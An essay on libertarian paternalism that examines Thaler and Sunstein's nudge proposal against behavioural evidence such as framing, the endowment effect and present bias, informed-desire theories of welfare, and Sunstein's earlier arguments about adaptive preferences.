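# Libertarian paternalism: how far may a planner correct choices that depart from rational choice?

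## Paternalism, nudges and the standard of rational choice

Libertarian paternalism is the view that governments, employers and other institutions may steer people towards choices that are better for them, provided that everyone stays free to choose otherwise. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, then colleagues at the University of Chicago, set it out in 2003 in two papers, a short one for economists and a long one for lawyers. They drew on behavioural economics, which uses psychological experiments to study how people choose. People in those experiments often chose inconsistently, making different choices between the same options when the wording, the order or the starting point changed. The proposal therefore depends on whether someone else may correct inconsistent choices, and by what standard the result would be a correction, which are questions of ethics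 as much as of economics.

### What counts as paternalism

Paternalism has an older, narrower sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes this will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Laws requiring motorcycle helmets meet all three. Dworkin's 1972 formula, which *Internal and External Paternalism* reproduces, mentioned only interference with "liberty of action". The addition of autonomy matters for nudges because a policy can leave every option open and still, on some views, interfere with how a person decides.

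Sunstein and Thaler drop the requirement that paternalism limit liberty. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices so as to make those people better off. The longer paper, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), treats the idea that paternalism always involves coercion as a misconception and uses the word descriptively, without implying criticism.

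Whether paternalism needs a justification depends partly on how it is defined. On Dworkin's definition it is an interference, and most people think an interference needs a justification. On Sunstein and Thaler's broader definition a health warning is paternalistic, and so presumably is a friend's advice, which hardly anyone thinks needs defending. Showing that paternalism in the broad sense is harmless therefore does little to justify paternalism in the narrow sense. The broad definition also seems to conflict with Sunstein and Thaler's claim that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager cannot avoid influencing what people eat, because the food has to be in some order. But a manager who chose the order by lot would not be trying to benefit the diners, so by Sunstein and Thaler's own definition the influence would not be paternalistic.

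A planner is anyone who designs the conditions under which others choose. Thaler and Sunstein include everyone "from human-resource directors to bureaucrats to kings", and in later work they prefer the term "choice architect". A default is what happens to a person who makes no active choice. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object, enrolment is the default. A nudge, a term from their 2008 book *Nudge*, is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without banning any option or changing incentives much. It should also be easy to avoid. Reminders, warnings and defaults can all be nudges.

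Not every nudge is paternalistic, even in the broad sense. A campaign against littering steers people for the sake of others. Sunstein (2025), in *Nudges and Nudging*, counts nudges against polluting as a way to correct market failures. Paternalistic nudges aim to benefit the person being nudged, and Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves".

With that test they mean to stay on the weak side of another of Dworkin's distinctions, between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, and so may insist that a motorist who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist is willing to overrule the ends too, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if the rider cares more about the wind in their hair than about safety.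 Libertarian paternalism claims to be means paternalism, in which the planner corrects how people pursue their goals but leaves the goals to them.

People disagree about which policies the experiments justify. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, an essay from early November 2025, Sunstein describes three camps. Coercive paternalists think the findings greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists think they support measures that keep choice open, such as warnings and automatic enrolment. Antipaternalists think they justify, at most, efforts to make people better at choosing. Sunstein treats these positions more as presumptions than as creeds, and he accepts some mandates although he is a libertarian paternalist.

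In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, the journal article that followed, Sunstein (2026) argues that the choice among the camps depends on facts about the choosers. Libertarian paternalism is better than coercion where people differ, the case for coercion is stronger where all or most people err, and antipaternalism makes sense where people differ but are well informed and unbiased. To apply this, a planner needs a standard for judging who is erring, and the one economists already had was the theory of rational choice.

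### What rational choice theory assumes

Economists have traditionally assumed that each person's preferences over outcomes are stable and do not depend on context. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, does so whichever the waiter mentions first. For choices under risk, the standard theory is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived in the 1940s from a few simple principles. Each outcome x has a utility, u(x), which represents how much the person values it. A gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q is worth p·u(x) + q·u(y), and a rational person chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. The theory does not restrict tastes, so cautious and reckless people can both be rational, with different utilities.

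The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, list four substantive assumptions behind the theory and rank them by how hard they are to give up:

- Cancellation: a choice between two options should ignore any circumstance in which both give the same result. Many theorists reject this.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The usual defence is that anyone with circular preferences would pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began.
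- Dominance: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in all the others, take it.
- Invariance: two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. This is so basic that theorists usually take it for granted without stating it.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle that shows what a violation looks like. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, and many of the same people take the latter. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, which is only a choice of scale, the first preference means that u(500,000) is greater than 0.10·u(2,500,000) + 0.89·u(500,000). Subtracting 0.89·u(500,000)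 from both sides shows that 0.11·u(500,000) is greater than 0.10·u(2,500,000). The second preference means the reverse, so no set of utilities fits both.

Economists treat choices as evidence of welfare because, if people have stable preferences and act on them, an observer can infer their preferences from their choices. If a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, the observer can also infer what is good for them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe this as standard practice in economics, with preference satisfaction as the main test of whether a policy is good. Tversky and Kahneman add the practical arguments that people have incentives to learn from their mistakes and that competition tends to weed out those who don't.

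Sunstein and Thaler reply that how well people choose is an empirical question, and that the answer varies. A novice playing chess against an expert makes moves that a few hints would improve. People probably choose ice cream well, since they have tasted a lot of it, and medical treatments or investments less well. Sunstein and Thaler also cite US obesity rates, but these are weaker evidence than they suppose. The rates show that many people's diets harm their health, but a person can accept a health risk for the sake of food they enjoy. Experiments in which people choose inconsistently are stronger evidence, because they don't rely on an outside view of what is good for people.

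### Three departures

In Sunstein and Thaler's lead example, people are far more likely to agree to a risky medical procedure if they hear that, of those who have it, "90 percent are alive after five years" than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. Sunstein and Thaler don't give figures for the size of the effect, but Barbara McNeil and colleagues do for a closely related experiment in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). The researchers asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report the numbers that respondents saw. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after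 five.

Some respondents saw these figures stated as survivors and others as deaths. In the first group 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second. People evidently give more weight to removing a 10 percent risk of immediate death than to raising immediate survival from 90 to 100 percent, although these are the same change. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients. This result violates invariance, the assumption that no theorist wanted to give up, so it troubles economists more than Allais's puzzle does.

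Some of these effects may be more reasonable than they look. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because listeners also learn from a speaker's choice of words. If doctors tend to talk about survival when they favour a treatment, a patient who hears "survival" has some evidence that the doctor favours it, and would be foolish to ignore it. Sher and McKenzie find good evidence for this where the wording describes a single proportion, such as beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat", but are less sure about choices between gambles. So a planner can't assume that every response to wording is an error.

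*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports a second departure from rational choice, in an experiment that divided 77 students at random into three groups. Each seller received a coffee mug and said at which prices, from nothing up to $9.25, they would part with it. Buyers said at which prices they would buy a mug, and choosers said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. The median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, the median chooser valued it at $3.12, and the median buyer would pay $2.87.

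Sellers and choosers faced identical options, since both could go home with a mug or with the same sum of money, yet owning the mug for a few minutes more than doubled its value to the sellers. Wealth cannot explain the gap, because the two groups were in the same position. The usual explanation, loss aversion, is that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and only the sellers thought of the mug as something to lose. In *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better* (Chicago Booth, 2025), Thaler and Alex Imas report that the effect survives replication, with selling prices roughly twice buying prices. They add that the size of such effects varies a good deal with the setting, and this one disappears in some laboratory procedures.

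The third is present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits in a way that conflicts with one's own longer-term plans. Suppose someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because one more day of waiting seems trivial. A month later the same choice has become $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100. The ranking has reversed only because the earlier date has arrived. Impatience alone wouldn't produce this, since a consistently impatient person would have wanted the earlier payment all along. Thaler and Sunstein describe the result as a problem of self-control. A familiar example is planning to start saving next month and then putting it off month after month.

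### Which choice is the mistake?

In each case the choices are inconsistent by the theory's standard, but an inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which one to correct. Infante and colleagues make this point with the mugs. Owning a mug for a few minutes is no good reason to value it at twice as much, so the two valuations can't both be right. Either $7.12 is too high, $3.12 is too low, or both are wrong. Similarly, expected utility theory rules out the popular pair of choices in Allais's gambles, but a person could restore consistency by changing either one.

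Sometimes the mistake is easy to find. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000; the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent took the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. This pair is better whatever happens, and when people see the combined gambles, they always pick it. Infante and colleagues give an everyday example, in which households choose a supplier whose complicated tariff makes them pay more for the same energy. In both cases we can tell which choice was the error because nobody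 disputes that more money is better than less.

Mugs have no such ranking, and neither do most of the choices that interest a planner. In the lung cancer example, surgery offers a better chance than radiation of being alive in five years, but a one in ten chance of dying almost at once. Somebody who badly wants to see a grandchild born next month might sensibly choose radiation, and somebody with small children might choose surgery. Respondents' answers change with the wording, which shows that many of them had no firm view, but not which view they should have had.

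Infante and colleagues also discuss a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often for the same delivery time. Being hungry now is a poor reason to choose a particular snack for next week, but a planner who concludes that the workers really want apples is assuming that they prefer health to pleasure, which the inconsistency doesn't show.

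This matters especially for libertarian paternalism. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrides a real desire for the child's own good, without thinking the child is mistaken about liking chocolate. Sunstein and Thaler want a gentler planner, who helps people avoid what they would themselves recognise as errors. They therefore need a way to identify errors that relies neither on people's actual choices nor on the planner's own tastes. They call people's decisions inferior if they would change them with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". By that test, $7.12 is a mistake only if a seller with all those advantages would name a different price, and the experiment gives no evidence of what that price would be.

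## The welfare standard: what a person would want if fully informed

Sunstein and Thaler's test for an inferior decision is a version of the informed desire account, an older idea in moral philosophy that a person's good is what that person would want if they had the relevant information and reasoned well. The standard is attractive for a planner because it comes from people's own desires, so a planner who met it would not be imposing anyone else's values. It is less clear whether a planner could meet it, or whether it always gives an answer.

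### From actual desires to informed ones

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a reason to reject the view that whatever people want is good for them. Some kinds of conduct change people's desires until they want a lesser good more than a greater one. Such a man may die satisfied after "the life of a contented pig", though he could have had something better. (When poor or unjust circumstances shape people's desires, philosophers speak of adaptive preferences.) To meet this objection, Sidgwick wrote, one would have to define a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and imagined them adequately. Foresight alone is not enough, since a smoker can recite the statistics on lung disease without any sense of what breathlessness is like. Sidgwick himself called this definition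 elaborate.

A century later, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this standard into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the information relevant to a desire to mind repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. The procedure allows no appeal to values, so a strange desire that survives has the same standing as a desire for health.

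In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin describes an informed desire as one formed by appreciating the nature of its object, as when someone wants fame after grasping what famous people's lives are like. This brings desire close to a judgement of value. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Griffin held that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. If so, a reasonable desire responds to the worth of its object and does not create it.

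The version that philosophers discuss most in connection with nudges comes from Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*. It starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, and never errs in reasoning from ends to means. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's position, not on what A+ wants for herself, because the two may need different things. A+ has no use for more information, for example, but she might well want A to look for some.

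Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus does, and also knows that milk would make Lonnie's stomach trouble worse and that clear fluids would help quickly, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, all of which Lonnie-Plus knows, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. The same facts explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, perks up after drinking clear fluids while Lonnie stays listless.

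### One saver and her adviser

Saving for retirement is a harder case than a glass of milk, and closer to what Sunstein and Thaler have in mind. Suppose A earns $40,000 a year and pays 3 percent of it, $1,200, into a pension. She would rather travel than save more. Her employer matches what she pays in dollar for dollar, up to 6 percent of her salary, but she has never read that part of her contract, so she doesn't know she is giving up another $1,200 a year.

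Suppose a woman wants to save 3 percent of her income. If her actual desires determine what is best for her, 3 percent is best. Sidgwick would have her foresee what each rate of saving means for her at 35 and at 75, and imagine living on the resulting income. Brandt would count only the desires that survive going over the relevant facts often and vividly. Perhaps her parents quarrelled about money and she has avoided the subject ever since. That reluctance wouldn't count if it faded as she went over the figures. Her love of travel would count if it survived, whatever her relatives think of it. Griffin would ask whether she appreciates what travel and a secure old age each have to offer.

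A+ knows about the employer's matching payments, which are a strong reason to save at least 6 percent. She also knows that A once signed up to save 15 percent, gave up after four months and paid a penalty to withdraw the money. A+ would have no trouble saving 12 percent in A's job, but she knows that A would struggle to, so she might want A to want an automatic 8 percent. This is why Railton asks what A+ would advise A to do, not what A+ would choose for herself.

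Now suppose A has a heart condition that no doctor has found and is unlikely to reach seventy. A+ knows this and may want her to save less and travel soon, so full information doesn't always lead to advice to save more. An employer who enrols everyone at 8 percent may do most of them good, but it has not found out what each employee's A+ would advise. Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests, but sees no need to assume that everyone's interests are the same.

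The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why A's good, if it depends on her desires, should depend on desires she doesn't have. He compared improving desires to changing the battery of a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Improving people's desires likewise seems to make sense only if some things are good for them independently of what they desire, which desire theorists deny.

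Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the purpose of information is instead to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it has no desire for it, yet would benefit from eating some. Similarly, a careful tester trying to find a person's favourite ice cream would make sure that toothpaste wasn't affecting the first spoonful, without needing any view about which flavour ought to win. This seems a good answer for information. Whether it also works for willpower matters a great deal to libertarian paternalism.

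### From ignorance to irrationality

Sunstein and Thaler avoid contentious claims about what welfare is. Qizilbash (2021) argues in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism* that their test still commits them to an informed desire account. The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed a similar account. His "true preferences" are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Actual preferences can differ from true ones, he wrote, because of false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions.

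The gap between actual and true preferences matters for economics. According to a standard theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. In the theorem, being "better off" means better satisfying one's actual preferences. If welfare instead consists in satisfying true preferences, a market can meet every condition of the theorem and still serve people badly. Qizilbash sees in this the beginnings of what Sunstein calls behavioural market failures, where people's own errors justify intervention much as pollution does. Harsanyi, however, would allow coercion only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person concerned.

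Drawing on behavioural economics, Sunstein and Thaler add many errors to ignorance and carelessness, including sensitivity to wording, attachment to the status quo and present bias. They judge error by the theory of rational choice. This extends the informed desire account to new kinds of cases, and I doubt Sobel's defence covers them.

With more information, A learns what her options are like. She learns nothing new about travel or old age from having more willpower, which only changes which of her desires she acts on. Anyone who treats the resolute A as the better judge of A's good therefore needs a further reason. The usual reason is that the resolute choice is the prudent one, but this assumes that A wants above all to be prudent.

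### Could anyone be the adviser?

Other critics doubt that A+ is a possible person, or one whom A has reason to heed. Connie Rosati made two such objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, but an adviser who fully understands every option needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser must feel with them, and will then want her to stop. If she has little empathy herself, her adviser's wish may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of herself obsessed with chocolate would like it.

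Railton expects people to care more than this about what their informed selves would want. He thinks that someone who became vividly convinced that their informed self would want them not to want a thing would feel that this counted against pursuing it. He presents this as a psychological fact and admits that reason or logic may not require it. Norlin also regards it as an empirical question. The answer probably differs from person to person, which is awkward for a standard meant to apply to everybody.

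Rosati's other objection is about comparing whole lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes largely unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating some sensibilities or suppressing them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character on which to base a preference.

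Sobel (1994) had reached a similar verdict a year earlier in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calling the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern, lays out the options for informing the adviser. If she has not lived a life, she may lack information that only living it can give. If she lives the candidate lives one after another, the earlier lives will have changed her by the time she reaches the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts from different periods may conflict, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

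So Sobel could later defend the reason for informing desires even though he had argued that nobody can inform them fully. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections, too, apply only to full information. If the adviser knows everything that A herself is capable of knowing, the problem of incompatible personalities disappears, and Rosati may even accept the result. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

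A planner who settles for modest rather than full information loses little in some cases and a good deal in others. A person can learn that an employer matches pension contributions without becoming a different person. Comparing a youth full of travel with a comfortable old age is closer to Rosati's problem, because a woman of 35 can't fully know what will matter to her at 75, and at 75 she may no longer feel what travel was worth to her at 35.

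### Almost every choice is defective

In *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler write that so long as people are "not choosing perfectly", some change in how a planner presents the options could make their lives go better by their own preferences. Qizilbash objects that this standard is so high that it justifies a very wide range of interventions. Hardly any decision, from a sandwich to a career, would be exactly the same if the chooser had complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. By this test, almost every choice is defective, so it can't separate the mistakes that call for help from the way people ordinarily choose.

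Older informed desire accounts did not require preferences to meet the standards of modern rational choice theory. John Stuart Mill, who wrote before anyone had formulated its axioms, required a "competent judge" of two pleasures only to have experienced both. Griffin even allows informed preferences to be intransitive.

Planners don't choose perfectly either. A pensions manager lacks complete information about investments, let alone about the people who will depend on them, so the manager's decision about which employees need advice is probably defective by the same standard. The manager then needs advice about whom to advise. A consultant could give it, but the consultant is human too. This regress ends only with an ideal adviser, whom nobody can consult. The planner therefore either gets no guidance from the standard or has to guess what the adviser would want, and the guess may be wrong.

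In practice planners fall back on familiar goods such as health and financial security. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit first has not worked out what each diner would want with unlimited cognitive abilities. The manager reasonably thinks that health is good for people, but that is a view about ends. Qizilbash concludes that even people who equate welfare with informed preference and judge policies by their consequences have good reasons to resist the libertarian paternalist agenda. One reason is the likely result of any general rule that allowed interference on this scale.

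### One missing fact

The regress looks weaker when we consider what a planner has to know. Mill describes a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, doesn't know the danger, and can't be warned in time. Mill thought a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river". The passer-by knows one thing that the man doesn't, and can be confident that it would change the man's decision. In the same way, a pharmacist who recognised dehydration could help Lonnie, and a colleague could help A by mentioning the matching payments. None of these helpers has to be an ideal adviser or judge beforehand who reasons best.

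Railton gives some support to this reading. He thinks there are fairly definite answers about how a person's desires would change if their beliefs changed in a limited way. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. The planner can ask that limited question without working out everything the complete A+ would want.

The full-information standard justifies less of libertarian paternalism than its supporters would like. It covers ignorance, but the natural remedy for that is to inform people, which antipaternalists also accept. It can justify a default in some cases, since many employees never read their contracts and a 6 percent default would give them the match that most would choose if they did. But if A reads the contract, thinks about it and stays at 3 percent, the planner can no longer point to a missing fact. The sellers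 in the mug experiment knew every relevant fact about their mugs, and physicians, who presumably knew a good deal about surgery and radiation, were swayed by the wording as much as patients were. Supplying a missing fact would not correct most of the errors that made behavioural economics seem to offer a new case for paternalism.

### Whether there is an answer to find

For those errors a planner still needs something like the complete ideal. So far the difficulty has been finding out the facts, such as A's heart condition, which is there whether or not a doctor finds it. The experiments suggest a deeper difficulty. To arrive at A+, one has to start with A's present motives, add information and remove mistakes. If A's answers depend on how someone puts the question, her motives don't definitely rank the options, and somebody must construct a ranking before correcting it. Every way of doing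 this, by asking about gains or losses, today or next month, brings back the context effects that the correction was supposed to remove. A could then have several equally good idealised selves who give different advice. Sunstein and Thaler concede in their 2003 law review article that contextual influences make the meaning of "preferences" unclear.

Railton saw part of this problem. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so the definite answers about small changes might add up to a definite A+, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. He calls this "a big 'if'". Experiments in which order and wording alter choices make the condition more doubtful, but they don't settle the matter, because A+ would have every description in front of her at once. Seeing both descriptions doesn't always help, though. It did with Tversky and Kahneman's combined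 gambles, where one combination was plainly better, but a lung cancer patient can study the survival and mortality figures side by side and find nothing in them that ranks the treatments.

Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends coercive paternalism, argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people know their ends and are mostly unsure about the means. Many people do know their broad aims, but a planner who knows that someone values both health and pleasure still doesn't know how she ranks them. She has probably never had to rank them, because people choose between a particular chocolate bar and a particular apple, and over a lifetime they can have some of each.

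### Lists of goods

If planners rely on familiar goods anyway, they could do so openly. Griffin drew up a list of what he called prudential values, the things that make a characteristically human life go better. It includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and autonomy, which for Griffin partly consists in deciding for oneself. He wrote that he would not let someone who could do better take charge, "even if I constantly made a mess of my life." Harsanyi also later adopted a list, which includes "freedom to control our own lives."

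A planner with such a list can aim at what is good for A without imagining what A+ would want. If deciding for herself is part of what is good for A, correcting her mistakes deprives her of some of that good even when the correction is right. The planner must count this loss, which Sunstein and Thaler's test leaves out, though it is open to dispute how large the loss is when the correction is a default she can change in a minute. The list doesn't contain weights, so the planner can't use it to decide how much enjoyment A should give up for security.

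Another proposal draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things such as income and liberty that people can use whatever their plan of life. A planner would promote goods of this kind, including health, because most people's actual aims require them, and would no longer try to work out what an idealised self would want. The main considerations against a policy would be any loss of liberty or autonomy. Uncertainty about each individual matters less, since health risks are clearer for a population than for any one member of it. Welfare states already work this way when they provide health care and schooling and don't let citizens swap one for the other.

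The proposal works better than the search for a missing fact when harm builds up over many small choices. For example, a man enjoys salty snacks and doesn't want a heart attack. No single bowl noticeably changes his risk, so he is never choosing between that bowl and a heart attack, and his choices are poor evidence of what he wants over a lifetime. A planner who thinks about whole lives can take the accumulated harm into account.

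But the usual lists of primary goods leave out pleasure. Without it, the question about snacks becomes one of health against liberty, although the man would describe it as health against snacks, and the case for intervening looks stronger than it is. Griffin's list includes enjoyment, so it is fairer to the man. A's pension raises a different problem, because income now and income later are the same primary good. To recommend more saving, the planner has to add the principle that all stages of a life matter equally, or nearly so. Many people would accept that principle, but A may not.

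Rawls himself gave primary goods a smaller role in paternalism. As Qizilbash recounts, he wanted those who decide on another's behalf to follow that person's settled preferences, so far as these are not irrational, and to turn to primary goods only when they don't know those preferences. An employer who knows little about A beyond her salary would therefore turn to primary goods, but a sister who has heard A talk for years about seeing Patagonia could follow A's preferences.

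## Restrictions meant to make preferences more autonomous

Rawls's advice to follow a person's settled preferences works well for A, who earns a salary and can spend it as she likes. It is harder to defend when people formed their preferences with few options. A woman whose village never sent girls to school may want no schooling for herself or her daughters. In the 1980s and early 1990s several writers argued that governments need not defer to such preferences. One was Cass Sunstein, more than a decade before he and Thaler proposed libertarian paternalism. At that time he thought governments could restrict what people do, and he defended some restrictions as a way to make preferences more autonomous.

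### Wanting only what one can get

The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the process that changes the fox's mind adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't notice it happening, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. It also differs from learning, because the fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them. By contrast, someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will go on preferring it whichever is available.

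Elster turned this into a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. If a person prefers x to y when they have one set of options, they should not prefer y to x when they have another, though they may become indifferent between the two. The condition is hard for a planner to apply because it compares two situations, and the planner usually sees people in only one of them.

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the view that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, because it implies that a government does poor people no harm by keeping them from things they have stopped wanting. He wrote in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people in lasting hardship, such as a landless labourer or a dominated housewife, "may all take pleasures in small mercies". One of his examples was a health survey carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine.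 Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen had no reason to think the widows were healthier, so he took the gap as a sign of how little they had come to expect.

The informed desire account deals with some of these cases. A fox who wrongly believes the grapes are sour needs only to taste one. But the philosophers Richard Arneson and Wayne Sumner saw that an adaptive preference can survive full information. A woman may know what jobs pay, what the law allows and how other women live, and still want to stay at home because she learned as a child that respectable wives do. More facts won't change her mind if her upbringing also gave her the standard she uses to judge the facts. Sumner therefore required that people's judgements of their own lives be autonomous as well as informed.

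Information can sometimes change adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had felt no anger about their condition because they knew no other. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they were petitioning local officials for clean water and electricity. Whether information will change an adaptive preference must therefore be judged case by case, and a government that wants to go beyond informing people has to show that informing them is not enough.

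### Sunstein's case against taking preferences as given

Sunstein began to work out his position in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986) and gave its best-known statement in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). He argued against subjective welfarism, the view that governments should satisfy whatever preferences people already have. His main premise was that preferences depend on law, past consumption and culture. It is circular to justify laws by appealing to preferences that those laws helped produce.

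Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, discusses the economist Ronald Coase's argument about pollution. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the level of pollution will be the same whether the law gives a factory the right to pollute or gives its neighbours the right to clean air, because whoever values the right more will keep it or buy it. This assumes that the right is worth the same to people whether or not they already hold it, and the mug experiment on the endowment effect casts doubt on that.

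Suppose polluting is worth $150,000 a year to a factory. Its neighbours would pay $100,000 for clean air if they had no right to it, but would demand $220,000 to give that right up. If the law gives the factory the right to pollute, the pollution continues, because the neighbours won't offer enough to stop it. If the law gives the neighbours the right to clean air, the air stays clean, because the factory won't offer enough to buy that right. Each outcome matches the preferences people have under that law, so a legislator can't choose between the laws by asking what people prefer. The legislator can't avoid choosing either, since only anarchy would leave such rights unassigned.

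This shows that preferences can't settle every question about the law, but not what else should guide the legislator. Sunstein's guides were welfare and autonomy. He called decisions autonomous only if people reached them with "a full and vivid awareness of available opportunities", with the relevant information, and without illegitimate or excessive constraints on how their preferences form. The informed desire account already covers awareness and information. The condition about constraints adds a requirement about how a desire arose, not only whether it would survive reflection.

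That condition requires a view about justice. Everybody's preferences have causes, and a child who grows up loving music because her parents did is no less autonomous for it, so Sunstein has to say which influences are illegitimate. David Enoch, who objected to idealised desires in 2005, has since defended a similar view. He argues that adaptive preferences are less autonomous when injustice has caused them, and that this affects both how much satisfying them adds to a person's well-being and how strong the reasons against interfering are. A planner therefore needs to know how people came by their preferences and to judge correctly which of their circumstances were unjust.

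### What the government may do about it

Sunstein's 1991 paper defends several kinds of control, for different reasons. Some put into effect judgements that people make as citizens but don't act on as consumers. Many voters want high-quality public broadcasting but watch situation comedies, or want the law to protect endangered species they will never see. Sunstein thought that a democracy may act on these considered judgements rather than treat viewing figures as the truth about what people want. Consumer choices differ from these judgements partly because of free riding. One person's choice in a shop does almost nothing for a species, so it is weak evidence of how much that person cares.

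Controls of that kind are often not paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay on paternalism discusses laws that limit the working week to forty hours. Workers may all want shorter hours, yet each may have a reason to work longer if the others don't, so they need a law to get what they already want. Such a law doesn't correct anybody's judgement. The same reasoning applies to protecting endangered species, but it applies less well to regulating broadcasting, because a viewer who wants a better programme can often just watch one.

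Sunstein also wanted governments to act where unjust conditions or a lack of opportunities had narrowed people's preferences. His examples include women who accept unequal roles partly because rejecting them brings stigma. Laws against sex discrimination open jobs to women who already want them, but they may also change what other women want. Sunstein counted this change in preferences as a benefit of the laws, whereas a subjective welfarist could count only the jobs opened to women who already wanted them.

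Addictive substances raise a further problem because consuming them changes a person's later preferences for them. Sunstein described this as a collective action problem within one person. Suppose that a first year of smoking is worth 3 to someone and a year without smoking is worth 2. Once the habit has formed, another year of smoking is worth only 1, but a year of withdrawal is worth minus 1. Someone who looks only one year ahead will smoke every year. Over ten years that adds up to 3 + (9 × 1) = 12, while never starting would have given 20. Each choice follows the smoker's preferences at the time, yet the smoker ends up worse off on the same scale. The problem is short-sightedness rather than injustice, which is why this part of the 1991 argument looks so much like the later work on present bias.

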